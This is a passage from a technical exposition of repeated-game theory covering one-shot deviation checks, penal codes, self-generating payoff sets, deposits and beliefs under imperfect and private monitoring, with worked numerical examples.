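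The size of the stake matters more. The paper estimates that actual stakes are 1,000 to 10,000 times the reward per round. If so, the expected penalty is at least 0.5r even at the lowest audit and slashing rates, which exceeds the largest saving the paper considers, 0.4r. Permanent cheating from the start would then be unprofitable in all three systems. With the parameters above and a stake of 1,000r, cheating once becomes profitable only after ten detections. The weakness in proportional slashing is real, but the reported profits depend on providers holding much smaller stakes than the paper estimates.

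### Keeping the penalty large enough

The check at all histories also suggests repairing the protocol by keeping the stake above Δ/(cα) for as long as the provider can act. Confiscating the whole stake achieves this, since a provider that has been caught cannot continue. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, full confiscation made every cheating strategy unprofitable, but one false detection would ruin an honest provider.

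Excluding providers whose stake falls below a minimum can also work if the minimum is high enough. The paper finds that exclusion at 1–10% of the initial stake barely reduces the gain, because the provider can cheat profitably until it is excluded. But if the minimum is Δ/(cα), every provider still in the system passes the one-shot check. With a minimum of 125r and an initial stake of 245r, a provider can be detected three times and remain in the system, and honesty is subgame perfect at every discount factor.

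The paper's solution makes audits more frequent after suspicious behaviour, raises the slashing rate for providers with a bad record and delays withdrawals of stake. The proof covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate, and the paper leaves other deviations as an open problem. A one-shot check finds a small gap even on the path. For δ = 0.98, the paper lists a minimum stake of 114r. A provider with a clean record then faces an expected penalty of 0.01 × 0.2 × 114r = 0.228r for a saving of 0.25r, so it gains by cheating once. This gain is well within the paper's tolerance of 1% of the honest payoff.

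Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, instead requires providers to restore their stake after each slash before they can work again. The model assumes that they can always do so immediately, so the stake is the same in every active round. Providers also have a reputation. One failed audit puts them on the lowest probation tier, which pays the least, and they need several passes in a row to return to good standing. Compliance is optimal at every tier and in every private state, such as a period of high costs, if and only if

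λS + δΦ ≥ Γ.

λ is the fraction slashed, and Φ is the smallest loss of continuation payoff from failing an audit instead of passing it, across all tiers. Γ is the largest ratio of the gain from deviating to the resulting increase in the probability of failure, across all private states and profitable deviations. The condition assumes that every profitable deviation makes failure more likely, and that no action at least as costly as compliance makes it less likely.

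Without reputation, Φ is zero. If honest providers also never fail and cheating saves Δ, then Γ = Δ/c and the condition becomes cλS ≥ Δ. This is the one-round test, which now applies at every history because the stake no longer shrinks. With reputation, the condition is hardest to meet on the lowest probation tier, where a provider loses the least by failing again. Qazi assumes that compliant providers sometimes fail audits, so they reach this tier too, and even an on-path check must include it.

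## Constructing equilibria from one-period incentive constraints

The checks so far start from a given protocol. A designer can also start by choosing continuation payoffs and then look for play that produces them. This is possible because a one-shot inequality depends on the future only through the agent's continuation payoff if it complies and its continuation payoff if it deviates.

### One punishment path for each agent

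*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) describes a strategy profile by n + 1 *paths*, where n is the number of agents and a path is an infinite list of action combinations, one per round. One path is the intended course of play, and each agent also has a punishment path. In a *simple strategy profile*, the agents follow the intended path until one of them deviates alone, and then they start that agent's punishment path. If an agent deviates alone from any punishment path, including its own, they start that agent's punishment path from its first round. They ignore simultaneous deviations.

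Every history leads to a position on one of these paths, so checking the paths covers all histories. Write vⱼ(t) for agent j's continuation payoff at round t of the current path, dⱼ(t) for the most it could earn in that round by deviating, and pⱼ for the value of its punishment path from the start. The profile is subgame perfect if and only if

vⱼ(t) ≥ (1 − δ)dⱼ(t) + δpⱼ

for every agent, every path and every round. Only the most tempting action matters, because every deviation by j has the same consequence.

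In the first round of j's own punishment, vⱼ(t) equals pⱼ, so the inequality reduces to pⱼ ≥ dⱼ(t). An offender therefore accepts its punishment if the whole path is worth at least as much as the best payoff it could get in that first round. With one round of amends in the donation game, the path is worth 3δ − 1 and the offender could get 0 by refusing, so it accepts if δ ≥ 1/3. Abreu concludes that under discounting there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime". Restarting the same path can deter even an agent that would gain in the current round by refusing its punishment.

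Harsher punishments can support cooperation among less patient agents. Ray's 2006 lecture notes *Repeated Games* work through an example of Abreu's in which two firms choose low, medium or high output:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 10, 10 | 3, 15 | 0, 7 |
| **Medium** | 15, 3 | 7, 7 | −4, 5 |
| **High** | 7, 0 | 5, −4 | −15, −15 |

The firms want to keep output low and earn 10 each. In the stage game's only equilibrium in pure actions, both choose medium and earn 7. The notes compare four punishments:

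| Punishment path | Offender's payoff at δ = 0.65 | Lowest δ | Where the constraint binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose medium forever | 7 | 5/8 = 0.625 | Intended path |
| Both choose high once, then low forever | 1.25 | 3/5 = 0.6 | Start of the punishment |
| Offender medium and other high once, then offender low and other medium forever | 0.55 | 4/7 ≈ 0.571 | Offender's side of the punishment |
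| Offender low and other high forever | 0 | 8/15 ≈ 0.533 | Other firm's side of the punishment |

In the last row, the offender is already choosing its best reply. The other firm earns 7 but could earn 15 in one round by switching to medium output. It complies only because switching would trigger its own punishment, which is worth 0.

### The worst equilibrium is the best threat

The punishment payoff pⱼ appears only on the right side of the inequality, so lowering it relaxes every constraint on agent j. But the threat has to be credible, so pⱼ cannot be lower than j's payoff in its worst subgame perfect equilibrium. Abreu shows that under discounting each agent has such a worst equilibrium in pure protocols.

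Simple profiles can therefore support every path that pure subgame perfect equilibria can. If j deviates from such an equilibrium's path, play continues with some equilibrium, which gives j at least its worst equilibrium payoff. Replacing that continuation with j's worst equilibrium path makes deviating no more attractive and leaves the intended path unchanged. The worst paths also come from equilibria, so the same replacement deters deviations from them. Abreu calls the collection of worst paths an *optimal penal code*.

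According to Ray's notes, these paths can be hard to compute. They are easy to find in the donation game, because permanent mutual withholding gives an offender a payoff of 0, the lowest that any punishment can force on it.

In other games, punishing an offender can hurt the punishers more than the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991), in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, deal with this by splitting each punishment path into two phases. The others first hold the offender to its *security level*, the lowest payoff they can force on an agent that responds optimally. Everyone then moves to a phase that gives each punisher a bonus, which a punisher forfeits if it deviates. Checking single deviations in each phase proves a *folk theorem*: sufficiently patient agents can sustain any feasible payoffs above their security levels, provided the payoffs can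 vary independently enough for the bonuses to work. Ray's notes give an example where this condition fails because three agents always receive the same payoff, so any bonus for the punishers also goes to the offender. Every equilibrium of that game gives each agent at least 1/4, although the security level is 0.

The intended path also needs checking in every round, even if its average payoff is high. Suppose Ann and Bob take turns helping for k rounds each, and both withhold permanently after any deviation. Each averages 1 in the long run, whatever k is. But when Ann starts a stretch of helping, her continuation payoff is (3δᵏ − 1)/(1 + δᵏ), and she can get 0 by withholding. At δ = 0.9, she complies only if k is 10 or less. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore construct paths that deliver a target payoff exactly and keep every continuation payoff close to it. These paths let agents reach payoffs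 between those of the stage game without a shared lottery.

Regulators may want to break such an equilibrium instead of building one. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, study pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error to keep prices high. They assume that the learned behaviour amounts to a simple strategy profile. A punishment can then deter price cuts only if an algorithm acts differently after its rival cuts prices than after its rival complies. They subtract a penalty proportional to this difference from the algorithm's reward. This substantially reduced collusion in simulated markets.

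### Choosing payoffs instead of paths

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, take this approach further by working with sets of payoffs. Let W be a set of payoff combinations, each listing one payoff per agent, that the designer may promise from the next round on. W *enforces* a payoff combination v if there are an action combination a and a rule w that assigns a member of W to every possible outcome of the round, such that for every agent i

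- vᵢ = (1 − δ)uᵢ(a) + δwᵢ(a), so that today's payoff and the promise add up to v, and
- vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ)uᵢ(a′) + δwᵢ(a′) for every a′ that differs from a only in i's action, so that no agent gains by deviating today.

B(W) is the set of all payoff combinations that W enforces. W is *self-generating* if W ⊆ B(W), so the designer can deliver every promise in W using only promises in W.

In the donation game, W = {(0, 0), (2, 2)} is self-generating when δ ≥ 1/3. Both agents withhold to deliver (0, 0), and the promised payoffs stay at (0, 0) whatever they do. Both agents help to deliver (2, 2), and the promised payoffs stay at (2, 2) if they do and drop to (0, 0) otherwise. This is the Grim Strategy written in terms of payoffs, with the same constraints as before.

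The penance profile's payoffs, (2, 2), (−1, 3) and (3, −1), do not form a self-generating set, because none of them gives Ann a continuation payoff low enough to deter her from skipping a round of penance.

> If W is bounded and self-generating, every payoff combination in W is the payoff of a subgame perfect equilibrium.

To prove this, we build a joint machine whose states are the members of W. For each state x, we choose an action combination and a rule w that enforce x. The agents take those actions and observe the outcome, and the machine moves to the state that w assigns to that outcome. Self-generation ensures that the new state is in W, so the machine prescribes actions after every history. It may have infinitely many states.

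Next, we check that an agent in state x really receives x. Write uᵗ and xᵗ for agent i's stage payoff and promised payoff t rounds later if everyone complies. Applying the first condition T times gives

xᵢ = (1 − δ)(u⁰ + δu¹ + … + δᵀ⁻¹uᵀ⁻¹) + δᵀxᵀ.

Because W is bounded, the last term vanishes as T grows, so the promise equals the discounted payoff from following the machine.

If an agent deviates once and then returns to the machine, its continuation payoff is the promised value that w assigns to the deviation. The second condition therefore holds exactly when no one-shot deviation is profitable in state x. Since the condition holds in every state, no one-shot deviation is profitable after any history, and the one-shot theorem then rules out all longer profitable deviations.

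Without boundedness, a designer could keep raising the promised payoffs forever without delivering them. Suppose W contains every pair of numbers, and the designer promises Ann and Bob 10 each at δ = 0.9. If both help today, the promise for tomorrow has to be (10 − 0.2)/0.9, or about 10.89, then 11.88 the day after, and it keeps growing. The conditions hold in every round, but the agents never receive more than 2.

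Levin (2006) explains in *Repeated Games II* that the set E of all equilibrium payoffs satisfies E = B(E). Every equilibrium payoff splits into a payoff today and equilibrium payoffs from tomorrow on. E is therefore the largest bounded self-generating set, and we can look for it by starting with a set that is too large and applying B repeatedly.

If we consider only profiles in which Ann and Bob always act alike, one number describes both payoffs. We start with the interval from 0 to 2. At δ = 0.3, mutual help would need a promised future payoff of at least 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33, which is above the maximum of 2. Only mutual withholding remains, so the interval shrinks to [0, 0.6], then [0, 0.18], and in the limit to 0 alone.

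At δ = 0.9 the interval does not shrink. Mutual help delivers any payoff from 0.3 to 2, and mutual withholding delivers any payoff from 0 to 1.8, so every payoff between 0 and 2 is an equilibrium payoff. To receive exactly 1, the agents can help whenever the promised payoff is at least 0.3 and withhold otherwise. This produces a protocol few designers would find by guessing strategies: the agents help for six rounds, withhold for nine, help for one, and so on. Any deviation leads to permanent withholding.

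### Noisy public signals

The same method works when agents cannot see each other's actions but all see a signal that depends on those actions. Levin's examples include firms that see the market price but not each other's output, and buyers who see a product's quality but not the effort behind it. A protocol is *public* if it depends only on past signals. A *perfect public equilibrium* is a profile of public protocols that is a Nash equilibrium of the continuation game after every history of signals.

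Subgame perfection is too weak here. An agent that does not know what the others did usually cannot identify the exact history, so few histories start a subgame. Public protocols avoid this problem because the others' future behaviour depends only on signals that everyone has seen. If the others ignore their private records of their own actions, an agent gains nothing by using its private record.

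In the adapted definition of B(W), w assigns a promise to each signal instead of each action combination, and both conditions use the expected values of the promises. The proof stays the same, except that the machine now changes state according to the signal, and the one-shot theorem applies at every public history.

Suppose Ann and Bob see a good signal with probability 0.9 if both help and 0.5 if one of them withholds, and their own payoffs reveal nothing more. They help until the first bad signal and then withhold forever. At δ = 0.9, the payoff v from the start satisfies

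v = 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × v,

so v = 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05. If Ann withholds once, she gains 1 now, and the chance of a good signal falls by 0.4. Without the factor 1 − δ, continued cooperation is worth 1.05/0.1 ≈ 10.53, so she loses 0.9 × 0.4 × 10.53 ≈ 3.79. The constraint 1 ≤ 3.79 holds easily, and the profile is an equilibrium.

Yet the agents receive only about half of the 2 they would get from permanent mutual help. Nobody ever deviates, but a bad signal still arrives after ten rounds on average and ends cooperation. When agents see each other's actions, a harsh punishment costs nothing because they never carry it out. With noisy signals they do carry it out, so unnecessary harshness is expensive. In this example, two rounds of withholding are enough:

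| Punishment after a bad signal | Loss from withholding once, for a gain of 1 | Payoff at δ = 0.9 | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.66 | 1.83 | No |
| 2 rounds | 1.17 | 1.71 | Yes |
| 5 rounds | 2.15 | 1.46 | Yes |
| Permanent | 3.79 | 1.05 | Yes |

No equilibrium in which both agents always act alike, without randomising their own actions, pays more than 1.75, however patient they are. Let v now be the highest such payoff, and let L be the fall in continuation payoff when the signal is bad instead of good. To deter withholding, δ × 0.4 × L must be at least 1 − δ. The promise after a good signal cannot exceed v, so

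v ≤ (1 − δ) × 2 + δv − δ × 0.1 × L.

Substituting the smallest L that deters withholding gives v ≤ 2 − 0.1/0.4 = 1.75. The agents can reach this limit at δ = 0.9 by using a public lottery to start permanent punishment after about 16% of bad signals. The lottery chooses only between the highest and lowest available payoffs. Abreu and colleagues show that efficient equilibria can often take this "bang-bang" form.

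When punishments depend on signals, an agent may also be tempted to help during a punishment to end it sooner. Levin considers a profile in which both agents withhold after a bad signal and help again after a good one. Suppose the good signal has probability 0.2 when both withhold and 0.5 when one of them helps. With the payoffs of the donation game, the profile is an equilibrium only for δ between about 0.67 and 0.77, because less patient agents would withhold after a good signal and more patient agents would help after a bad one.

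Part of the loss arises because a bad signal does not reveal which agent withheld, so both have to suffer. Levin summarises a 1994 folk theorem by Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin for signals rich enough to distinguish one agent's deviations from another's. A profile can then shift payoffs from the apparent offender to the others instead of reducing the total, and patient agents can come arbitrarily close to efficiency. They generally cannot reach it exactly, because delivering an efficient combination of payoffs may require promising the same future payoffs after every signal, which removes the incentive to comply.

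### Protocols that work for all patient agents

Self-generation depends on a single value of the discount factor δ, which a designer may not know. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, look for profiles that remain equilibria at every δ above some threshold. The Grim Strategy qualifies because it is an equilibrium for every δ ≥ 1/3. Self-generation helps less with this problem because both B and the payoffs of a given profile change with δ, so the paper analyses actions directly.

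The requirement severely restricts randomisation. An agent mixes between two actions only if they are worth the same to it. As in the result on reactive protocols by Kalai and colleagues, two actions can be worth the same across a range of discount factors only if their payoffs are equal in every round, including the current one. In the donation game, helping always lowers the agent's current payoff by 1, so no agent can mix in such an equilibrium when actions are observable.

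With observable actions, the folk theorem holds with one change. Punishers may have to mix between actions to hold an offender to its security level, and they can now do so only if those actions give them the same payoff in the current period. In one of the paper's games, an opponent could hold player 1 to 1/2 by mixing between two actions, but one of them always gives the opponent a higher payoff. The harshest mixture that meets the new requirement leaves player 1 with 3/4, while the harshest pure action leaves player 1 with 1. The equilibria used in the proof are a variation on Abreu's simple profiles.

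Noisy signals tighten the restriction. In almost all games without a public lottery, agents can use only pure actions or equilibria of the stage game. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example with the donation game's payoffs, in which the good signal has probability 0.9 if both agents help, 0.8 if one does and 0.1 if neither does. Patient agents can then get at most 1 each in a symmetric equilibrium with pure actions (2 − 0.1/0.1, by the same calculation as before). If they withhold about 5% of the time, further withholding becomes easier to detect from the signal, and they can get about 1.04. But the promises that keep them indifferent have to match δ exactly, so a discount-robust protocol must give up this small gain.

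### Deposits when the last round is known

In the last round of a finite game, no future payoff can reward cooperation, so cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma unravels from the end. Money can replace the missing continuation payoff. In *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026), each agent makes a voluntary deposit with a neutral intermediary after seeing each round's actions. The intermediary returns the deposits at the end, except to the first agent that departed from the intended actions or refused to pay. After any deviation, the agents stop paying and play the stage-game equilibrium that is worst for the deviator.

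Two rounds of the donation game are enough to show how this works. Ann and Bob help in both rounds, and each deposits 1 after the first. In the last round, Ann gets 2 plus her refund of 1 if she helps, and 3 with no refund if she withholds, so she has no reason to withhold. At δ = 0.9, without the factor 1 − δ, her options in the first round are:

| Ann's choice in the first round | Total payoff |
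|---|---|
| Help and pay the deposit | 2 − 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 |
| Withhold help | 3 |
| Help but refuse to pay | 2 |

Helping and paying is best whenever δ ≥ 2/3. The deposit costs her only 0.1, because she gets it back one round later.

The general proof applies the one-shot theorem at every action and every payment. Its main result covers any path that the threat of a stage-game equilibrium can sustain with some margin in the infinite game. If the finite game is long enough, the agents can follow the same path until the last round. Early on, the value of future cooperation is enough to deter deviations, so the refund matters only near the end.

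Small deposits can build up a large refund at a limited cost. If each agent pays 0.01 per round, the present value of all its payments is at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the game lasts. After 101 rounds the refund is 1.01, which is enough to sustain help in the last round. Paying later reduces the cost further. A single deposit of 1 in the second-to-last of 101 rounds costs about 0.000003, valued at the start of play.

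Unlike proportional slashing, this rule takes the first deviator's whole refund. The agents then play an equilibrium of the stage game, so no penalty is needed to deter a second deviation. The agents do not have to commit to anything, but the intermediary must commit to a refund rule that it announces before the game begins. It must also see every action and payment and keep the money safe.

Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) study voluntary payments between agents in games with public signals, including games whose stage changes over time. A simple class of strategy profiles achieves every perfect public equilibrium payoff at every discount factor. In these profiles, play on the intended path does not depend on past deviations or the round number. Each punishment combines an initial penalty with a later reward for accepting it.

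## Private information and beliefs about past play

When signals are public, every agent sees the same record and can work out what the protocol prescribes for the others. But in many protocols, agents see different things. A computer in a network sees the messages it sends and receives, but not those between other computers. If help fails to arrive, Ann may not know whether Bob withheld it or the network lost it. She must then act without knowing the history, and whether deviating benefits her depends on what she believes has happened.

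### One-shot gains at information sets

An agent cannot tell apart the histories in an information set, so its protocol must prescribe the same action, or the same probabilities over actions, at all of them. A one-shot deviation therefore changes the agent's choice at every history in one information set.

To value such a deviation, we need the agent's *belief* μ(h | I), which is the probability it assigns to history h when it is at information set I. The one-shot gain is the average of the gains at the individual histories:

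gᵢ(I, aᵢ) = Σ μ(h | I) gᵢ(h, aᵢ), summed over the histories h in I.

An *assessment* is a profile together with a belief for every information set. Bonanno (2010) explains in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I* that the profile describes what agents expect of the future and the beliefs describe what they think about the past.

If an information set arises with positive probability under the profile, Bayes' rule determines the belief there. The probability assigned to each history is its probability under the profile divided by the total probability of the set. At other information sets this would mean dividing by zero. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed letting every agent make mistakes with small probabilities, so that every history can occur, and taking the limit of the Bayesian beliefs as the mistakes vanish. Formally, an assessment (σ, μ) is *consistent*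 if there is a sequence of profiles σ¹, σ², … that give every action positive probability and converge to σ, and whose Bayesian beliefs converge to μ. A *sequential equilibrium* is a consistent assessment in which no agent, at any of its information sets, could raise its expected payoff by switching to another protocol.

### A bad plan that passes every check

If beliefs are arbitrary, the one-shot principle fails even in a game with two decisions. Suppose two states are equally likely, and an agent never learns which one holds. The agent can stay out, or enter and then choose a or b.

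| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter, then a | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Enter, then b | −5 | 0 | −2.5 |

The agent's protocol is to stay out, and to choose b if it ever enters. Suppose that after entering it would be certain of state 2, even though entry reveals nothing about the state. Under that belief, b yields 0 and a yields −1 at the second decision, so switching to a is not profitable. At the first decision, a one-shot deviation means entering and then choosing b, which yields −2.5. The protocol therefore passes both checks, even though entering and choosing a would yield 1.

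The telescoping proof fails here because the continuation payoff after entry does not cancel. The agent values "b after entry" at −2.5 when it decides whether to enter, but at 0 once it has entered. If it kept its original odds, the gain from switching to a would be 1 − (−2.5) = 3.5, and the two gains would add up to −2.5 + 3.5 = 1, the gain from the whole deviation.

Kreps and Wilson's condition rules out the unfounded certainty. Because the agent cannot see the state, it enters by mistake with the same probability in both states, say 1/k. Bayes' rule then gives each state probability 1/2 after entry for every k, and so also in the limit.

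We cannot avoid beliefs by checking each history separately. The agent would prefer a in state 1 and b in state 2, so neither action would pass the check in both states, although a is clearly the better choice for an agent that does not know the state.

### The link between earlier and later beliefs

The one-shot check does not require full consistency. *The One-Shot-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality* (Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth, 1996) shows that a weaker condition, *pre-consistency*, is sufficient. *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (Perea, 2002) proves that a still weaker condition, *updating consistency*, is both sufficient and necessary for the check to be valid for all possible payoffs.

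Updating consistency connects an agent's beliefs at two of its own information sets when one can follow the other. If, given the earlier belief and the others' protocols, the agent could reach the later information set with positive probability by some choice of its own actions, its later belief must be the Bayesian update of the earlier one. This holds even if the agent planned not to take those actions. In the example, the agent planned to stay out, but entering would certainly lead to the second decision, so it must keep its equal odds there.

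Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, proves sufficiency for finite games under a slightly stronger condition, *minimal consistency*. As in games where agents see everything, the proof undoes the last departures of a profitable deviation. At each information set where these departures occur, the agent's belief equals the one it would reach by updating from the point where the deviation began. So if restoring the prescribed action does no harm under the later belief, it does no harm under the earlier one. This step fails in the stay-out example, where restoring b in place of a raises the agent's expected payoff by 1 under its belief after entry but lowers it by 3.5 under its original odds.

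For discounted games without a last round, we can again cut off a deviation after enough rounds and work backwards from there. Vilaça and Rodrigues (2016), in *Accountability in Dynamic Networks*, sketch this proof for agents who exchange messages over a changing network, using Kreps and Wilson's definition of consistency.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose that, under a pure protocol, an agent's later belief differs from the update of its earlier one. Then some bet on the history has a negative expected value under the later belief and a positive one under the update. Let the payoff be that of the bet if the agent takes a particular unprescribed action at the later information set, and 0 otherwise. No one-shot deviation is profitable when the agent evaluates it using its belief at the information set where it occurs. But under the earlier belief, the agent would gain by going to the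 later information set and taking the bet.

For some payoffs, a broken link may do no harm. If *a* gave a payoff of −1 in both states, staying out would be the best plan whatever the agent believed after entry.

### Beliefs after a surprise

When an agent observes something its earlier belief ruled out, it cannot update that belief and has to form a new one. *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games* (Battigalli, Catonini and Manili, 2021) compares three standards for such revisions. The weakest only requires agents to update their previous beliefs whenever they can. In one of the paper's games, Isa chooses left or right while Joe decides whether to quit, and Isa is certain he will quit. If Joe continues, the weakest standard lets Isa's new belief about him depend on whether she went left or right, even though her own choice gives her no information about him.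 The stricter standards do not allow this.

They find that all three standards lead to the same predictions under *rationalizability*, which describes what agents might do if they reason about each other's rationality without necessarily expecting an equilibrium. Whether a plan is reasonable depends only on beliefs at information sets that the plan allows play to reach. If Isa goes right, it does not matter what she would have believed after going left.

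In an equilibrium, revised beliefs can matter a great deal because they determine how others respond to a deviation. In an example of Watson's, a state is good or bad with equal probability. A sender chooses a test of the state, and a receiver sees the test and its result. The sender always wants the receiver to act, while the receiver gains 1 by acting in the good state and loses 2 by acting in the bad one. The sender's best test is always positive in the good state and positive half the time in the bad state. A positive result then makes the good state 2/3 likely, which is just enough for the receiver to act. The receiver therefore acts with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 under a fully accurate test.

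Yet there is an assessment with minimally consistent beliefs in which the sender chooses the accurate test. If the sender picks any other test, the receiver concludes that the state is bad. Nobody can gain by any deviation, one-shot or longer, so the check works correctly, but the receiver's belief is implausible because the sender could not have known the state. Watson proposes a stronger condition, *plain consistency*, under which the receiver still updates beliefs about the state by Bayes' rule after a surprising choice by the sender.

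Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, argue for allowing more beliefs instead. Under Kreps and Wilson's condition, mistakes at different information sets are independent, but agents may suspect a common cause. Suppose three firms each decide whether to invest, and investing pays a firm the number of investors minus 1.5. Firms A and B choose at the same time, and firm C sees only B's choice before acting. In equilibrium, all three invest. If C sees that B has not invested, a sequential equilibrium requires C to remain certain that A has, so C invests and expects a payoff of 0.5. Merotto and Wolitzky also let C suspect that a shock has hit both A and B. C then stays out if it thinks A is less than 50% likely to have invested.

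This freedom means that one-shot checks are not enough on their own. Merotto and Wolitzky describe beliefs by giving each point in the game a rank, which measures how surprising it is to get there, and a probability relative to other points of the same rank. At an information set, an agent considers only the points with the lowest rank. In the stay-out example, we can give entry rank 1 in state 2 and rank 2 in state 1. These ranks satisfy their consistency condition and make the agent certain of state 2 after entry. Their definition still rules out the bad plan as an equilibrium, but only because they compare the agent's protocol with every alternative at each information set. To use one-shot checks instead, we would have to add updating consistency.

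Bonanno's similar definition ranks histories by plausibility and also compares whole plans. Bonanno notes that a version with single changes would need pre-consistency as an extra condition. Kreps and Wilson's condition further implies that an action must add the same amount of implausibility to a history's rank at every history in an information set. Entry must then have the same rank in both states, so the agent cannot rule out either state.

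### An agent that has deviated alone

Suppose Ann has broken the protocol, but everything she has observed is compatible with everyone else having complied. Vilaça and Rodrigues prove that, for her beliefs to be consistent, she must believe that everyone else did comply.

For agent i, let P₋ᵢ(h) be the probability that the other agents and chance produce their part of history h when the others follow σ. It is the product of the probabilities of all the actions in h except i's own. Suppose that P₋ᵢ(h) is positive for at least one history in the information set I. Then

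μ(h | I) = P₋ᵢ(h) / Σ P₋ᵢ(h′), where the sum covers all histories h′ in I.

Any history in which somebody else took an action that σ rules out therefore has probability 0.

To prove this, take the profiles σᵏ from the definition of consistency. Agents randomise independently, so the probability of h under σᵏ is Pᵢᵏ(h) × P₋ᵢᵏ(h), where the first factor covers i's own actions. Agent i remembers what it has seen and done, so all the histories in I contain the same actions by i, taken at the same information sets. The factor Pᵢᵏ(h) is therefore the same for all of them. It is also positive, so it cancels in Bayes' rule:

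μᵏ(h | I) = P₋ᵢᵏ(h) / Σ P₋ᵢᵏ(h′).

As k grows, each P₋ᵢᵏ(h) approaches P₋ᵢ(h). The denominator approaches a positive number, because at least one history in I is possible when the others comply. The right side therefore approaches the formula above, which completes the proof.

Ann's own departure may be extremely unlikely under the protocol, but it is equally unlikely at every history she considers possible, so its probability cancels out of her beliefs. Her departure therefore does not make departures by others any more plausible.

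Suppose Ann withholds help from Bob. The protocol requires Bob to report this to a third agent, Carol, and requires Carol to refuse to help anyone who has been reported. Carol then refuses to help Ann. Either Bob and Carol both followed the protocol, or Bob failed to report Ann and Carol refused by mistake. If each of them errs with probability 0.01, the odds favor the first explanation by 0.99² to 0.01², or 9,801 to 1. As the error probability goes to zero, the probability Ann assigns to being punished approaches 1.

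This lets the designer ignore beliefs at every information set that an agent can reach by deviating alone. The agent's incentives there depend only on the others' protocols, and the agent cannot justify deviating again by supposing that the others have stopped complying too. If Carol refuses to help when Ann has always complied, the result no longer applies, and Ann's belief about who broke the protocol may depend on which mistakes we assume are more likely.

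In a repeated game, updating consistency is enough for this result. Each agent knows in round 0 that the history is empty, and at the information sets in question every later belief must be an update of that knowledge. The stay-out example is the smallest case, with chance in the role of the other agents. Merotto and Wolitzky's condition is not enough, because Ann can still suspect under it that whatever made her deviate also affected Bob.

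### Private monitoring

The check can be hard even when we know how to compute beliefs. Under *private monitoring*, each agent sees only its own noisy signal of what the others did. Suppose Ann and Bob play the donation game with δ = 0.6, and each privately gets a good or bad signal about the other's action. Each signal is right with probability 0.9, errors are independent, and payoffs reveal nothing more. Both use a version of the Grim Strategy in which an agent helps until it has received a bad signal or has itself withheld, and then withholds forever.

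Because the signals are private, neither agent knows which state the other is in, whereas a public signal would move both into the punish state together. Suppose Ann gets a bad signal in round 0. Since the protocol requires Bob to help in that round, she is certain that the signal is wrong. She believes with probability 0.9 that Bob received a good signal about her and is therefore still in the help state. The protocol nevertheless requires her to withhold from now on.

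Suppose Ann makes a one-shot deviation by helping once more. This lowers her current payoff by 1 and, if Bob is still in the help state, raises the probability that he stays there by 0.8. Ann can expect 3/(1 − 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 3.19 from an agent in that state by withholding until he notices. If p is the probability she assigns to Bob still being in the help state, her gain without the factor 1 − δ is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 × 3.19p − 1, or about 1.53p − 1, which is positive when p exceeds about 0.65.

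| When Ann gets her first bad signal | Her belief that Bob is still in the help state | Gain from helping once more |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Round 1 | 0.45 | −0.31 |
| Many rounds later | 0.42 | −0.36 |

By round 1 there is a 10% chance that Bob has stopped helping, so a bad signal is as likely to be right as wrong, and withholding becomes optimal. But the protocol fails after a bad signal in round 0. Telling both agents to ignore that signal does not fix this, because each could then withhold in round 0 without consequence. A deterministic protocol that makes agents certain that the other is helping also makes them certain that bad signals are errors, yet it relies on them to punish after seeing one.

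A deviation also changes beliefs, because the deviator knows what it did and the other agent may have noticed. The next table shows Ann's belief that Bob is still in the help state, given that all her signals have been good.

| Start of round | Ann has always helped | Ann withheld in round 0 and has helped since |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.888 | 0.792 |
| 4 | 0.888 | 0.875 |
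| 5 | 0.888 | 0.886 |

Both columns approach 0.8875, one from above and one from below. After a single departure, Ann never again has exactly the belief that compliance would have given her, and her incentives differ too. If she withheld in round 0, the protocol requires her to keep withholding at the start of round 3, although at her belief of 0.792 she would gain about 0.21 by helping.

A state-by-state check no longer works when monitoring is private. A two-state machine gives two inequalities per agent under public monitoring, but under private monitoring it can lead to infinitely many beliefs about the other agent's state, and the inequality has to hold at each of them.

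### Making beliefs irrelevant

One response is to design protocols for which beliefs do not matter. The gain from a deviation at an information set is an average of the gains at its histories, weighted by the agent's beliefs. If no history has a positive gain, the average cannot be positive, whatever those beliefs are. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2005), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium *belief-free* if, at every point, the rest of each agent's protocol is optimal whatever the others have privately observed.

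In the stay-out example, no action after entry meets this standard. In the donation game, agents can meet it by being indifferent. If Ann sometimes helps and sometimes withholds, and Bob could be in any of his states in either case, both actions must be optimal against every state.

Suppose both agents help in round 0. Afterwards, each helps for certain after a good signal and with probability q after a bad one. When Ann helps, she pays 1 and raises the probability of a good signal by 0.8. This raises the probability that Bob helps in the next round by 0.8(1 − q), and his help is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to her now. His behaviour after that depends only on later signals. She is therefore indifferent if

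1.8 × 0.8 × (1 − q) = 1,

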